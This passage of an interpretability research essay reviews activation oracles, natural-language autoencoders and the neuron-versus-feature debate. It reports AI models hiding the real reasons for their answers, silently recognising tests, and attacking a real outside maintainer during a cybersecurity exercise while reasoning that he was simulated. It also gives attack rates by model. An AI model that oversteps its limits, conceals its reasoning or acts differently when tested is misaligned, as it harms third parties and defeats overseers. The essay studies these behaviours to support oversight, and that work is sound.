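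It is hard to know how much an oracle's answer depends on the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from the text, as anyone reading the transcript could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a goal is weak evidence that the goal is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented confident answers. The wording of a question can also suggest the content of an invented answer.

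Their alternative, the natural-language autoencoder, asks no question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which works like the r² scores for AlphaZero's probes. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

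A description can contain false sentences even when the reconstruction from it is good. The descriptions often mention phrases that don't appear in the text the model was reading. An overseer can catch those errors by looking at the text, but can't check a claim about the model's goals that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true.

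The descriptions have nevertheless led researchers to a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the user's first language were the main issue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

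Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then tests the method on a model with the same planted objective as Marks and colleagues' model, giving automated investigators no training data. It reports that investigators with the descriptions found the root cause in 12–15% of runs, while those without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward model's biases. The descriptions helped investigators connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, which is more valuable to an overseer than finding more habits, though they didn't help investigators find many more.

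I'm still cautious about calling this the discovery of an objective. An investigator won by establishing that the model contained information about its habits as documented biases of reward models. That is evidence of what the network represents, and a network could represent such biases without having the objective of exploiting them. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it contained some information about the invented paper before it processed any activations. The results also depended on the choice of layer. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

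### One neuron, or a pattern across many?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. On this view, single neurons are the wrong unit for an overseer to inspect.

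*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the evidence, including a famous example that Cammarata had helped to find. The essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how weak an activation counts and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that detects both "diy" and "do it yourself" could be counted as having one job or two.

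In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put the idea through tests it could have failed. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

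In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

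Part of the older view could still be right despite that last result, because each neuron could be readable while what an overseer cares about is spread over thousands of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in their prediction error to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation that lists every neuron involved would therefore get longer as models grow.

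Sparse autoencoders aren't clearly better than a model's own neurons for explaining its computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe the computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Neurons also have an advantage for auditing, because they are already part of the network and don't depend on which text someone chose for training an autoencoder. An autoencoder can lack a feature for reward-model bias, for example, if its training text never mentioned the subject.

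In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Settling the dispute would tell an overseer which units to read, but not what role each one plays in a decision.

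### Written reasoning and the reasons for an action

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which no Atari agent does. The text is usually plausible. An overseer can test whether it is also faithful by changing part of the input, then checking whether the action changes and whether the text mentions that part.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The change in behaviour is good evidence that the added line affected the answer, but a reader of the model's text would not have learned this.

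The descriptions of the model's activations did mention the reward. To test these descriptions, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change. The behaviour depended on the exact prompt, so the result shows that such omissions can occur but not how often they do.

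In a second case, the model had to use a tool to do arithmetic, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate analysis of which internal features affected the answer supported this. Someone reading only the transcript might suppose that the model had misread the tool's output.

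Models may also recognise a test without writing that they have. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote that it did. On a standard set of programming problems the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. These figures are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model suspected a test. Such suspicion would complicate repeating the CoinRun experiment with a language model, because the method assumes that an agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

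### Changing the facts after a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the internet. In the most severe case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

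The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Taken at face value, this explains the attack as a misperception and implies that the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that implication in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so that it couldn't affect anyone. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

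After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, so the explicit ban changed its conduct far more than the facts that made the ban necessary.

This counts heavily against simple misperception. The model may still have represented the maintainer as simulated while it was attacking, since the answers came from a separate exchange. It did sometimes write that the maintainer was simulated, despite the added information, but its arguments were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed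 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

The investigators call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it serves to get the task done. I find that likely, but the one-sided errors could have a more innocent cause, since a model that knows it is in an exercise has some reason to expect simulated people. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The investigators had no information about Mythos 5's training that could show which explanation is right.

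Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

The investigators then built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down when it didn't.

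| Model | Attempted delivery | Main written reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
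| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their written reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Behaviour alone doesn't show this possible difference, which could be tested by removing the obstacles. However, these reasons are the models' own accounts, and the investigators describe the classification of reasons as only indicative.

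The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret, because these models may have better objectives or may be better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra presents a different difficulty, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.
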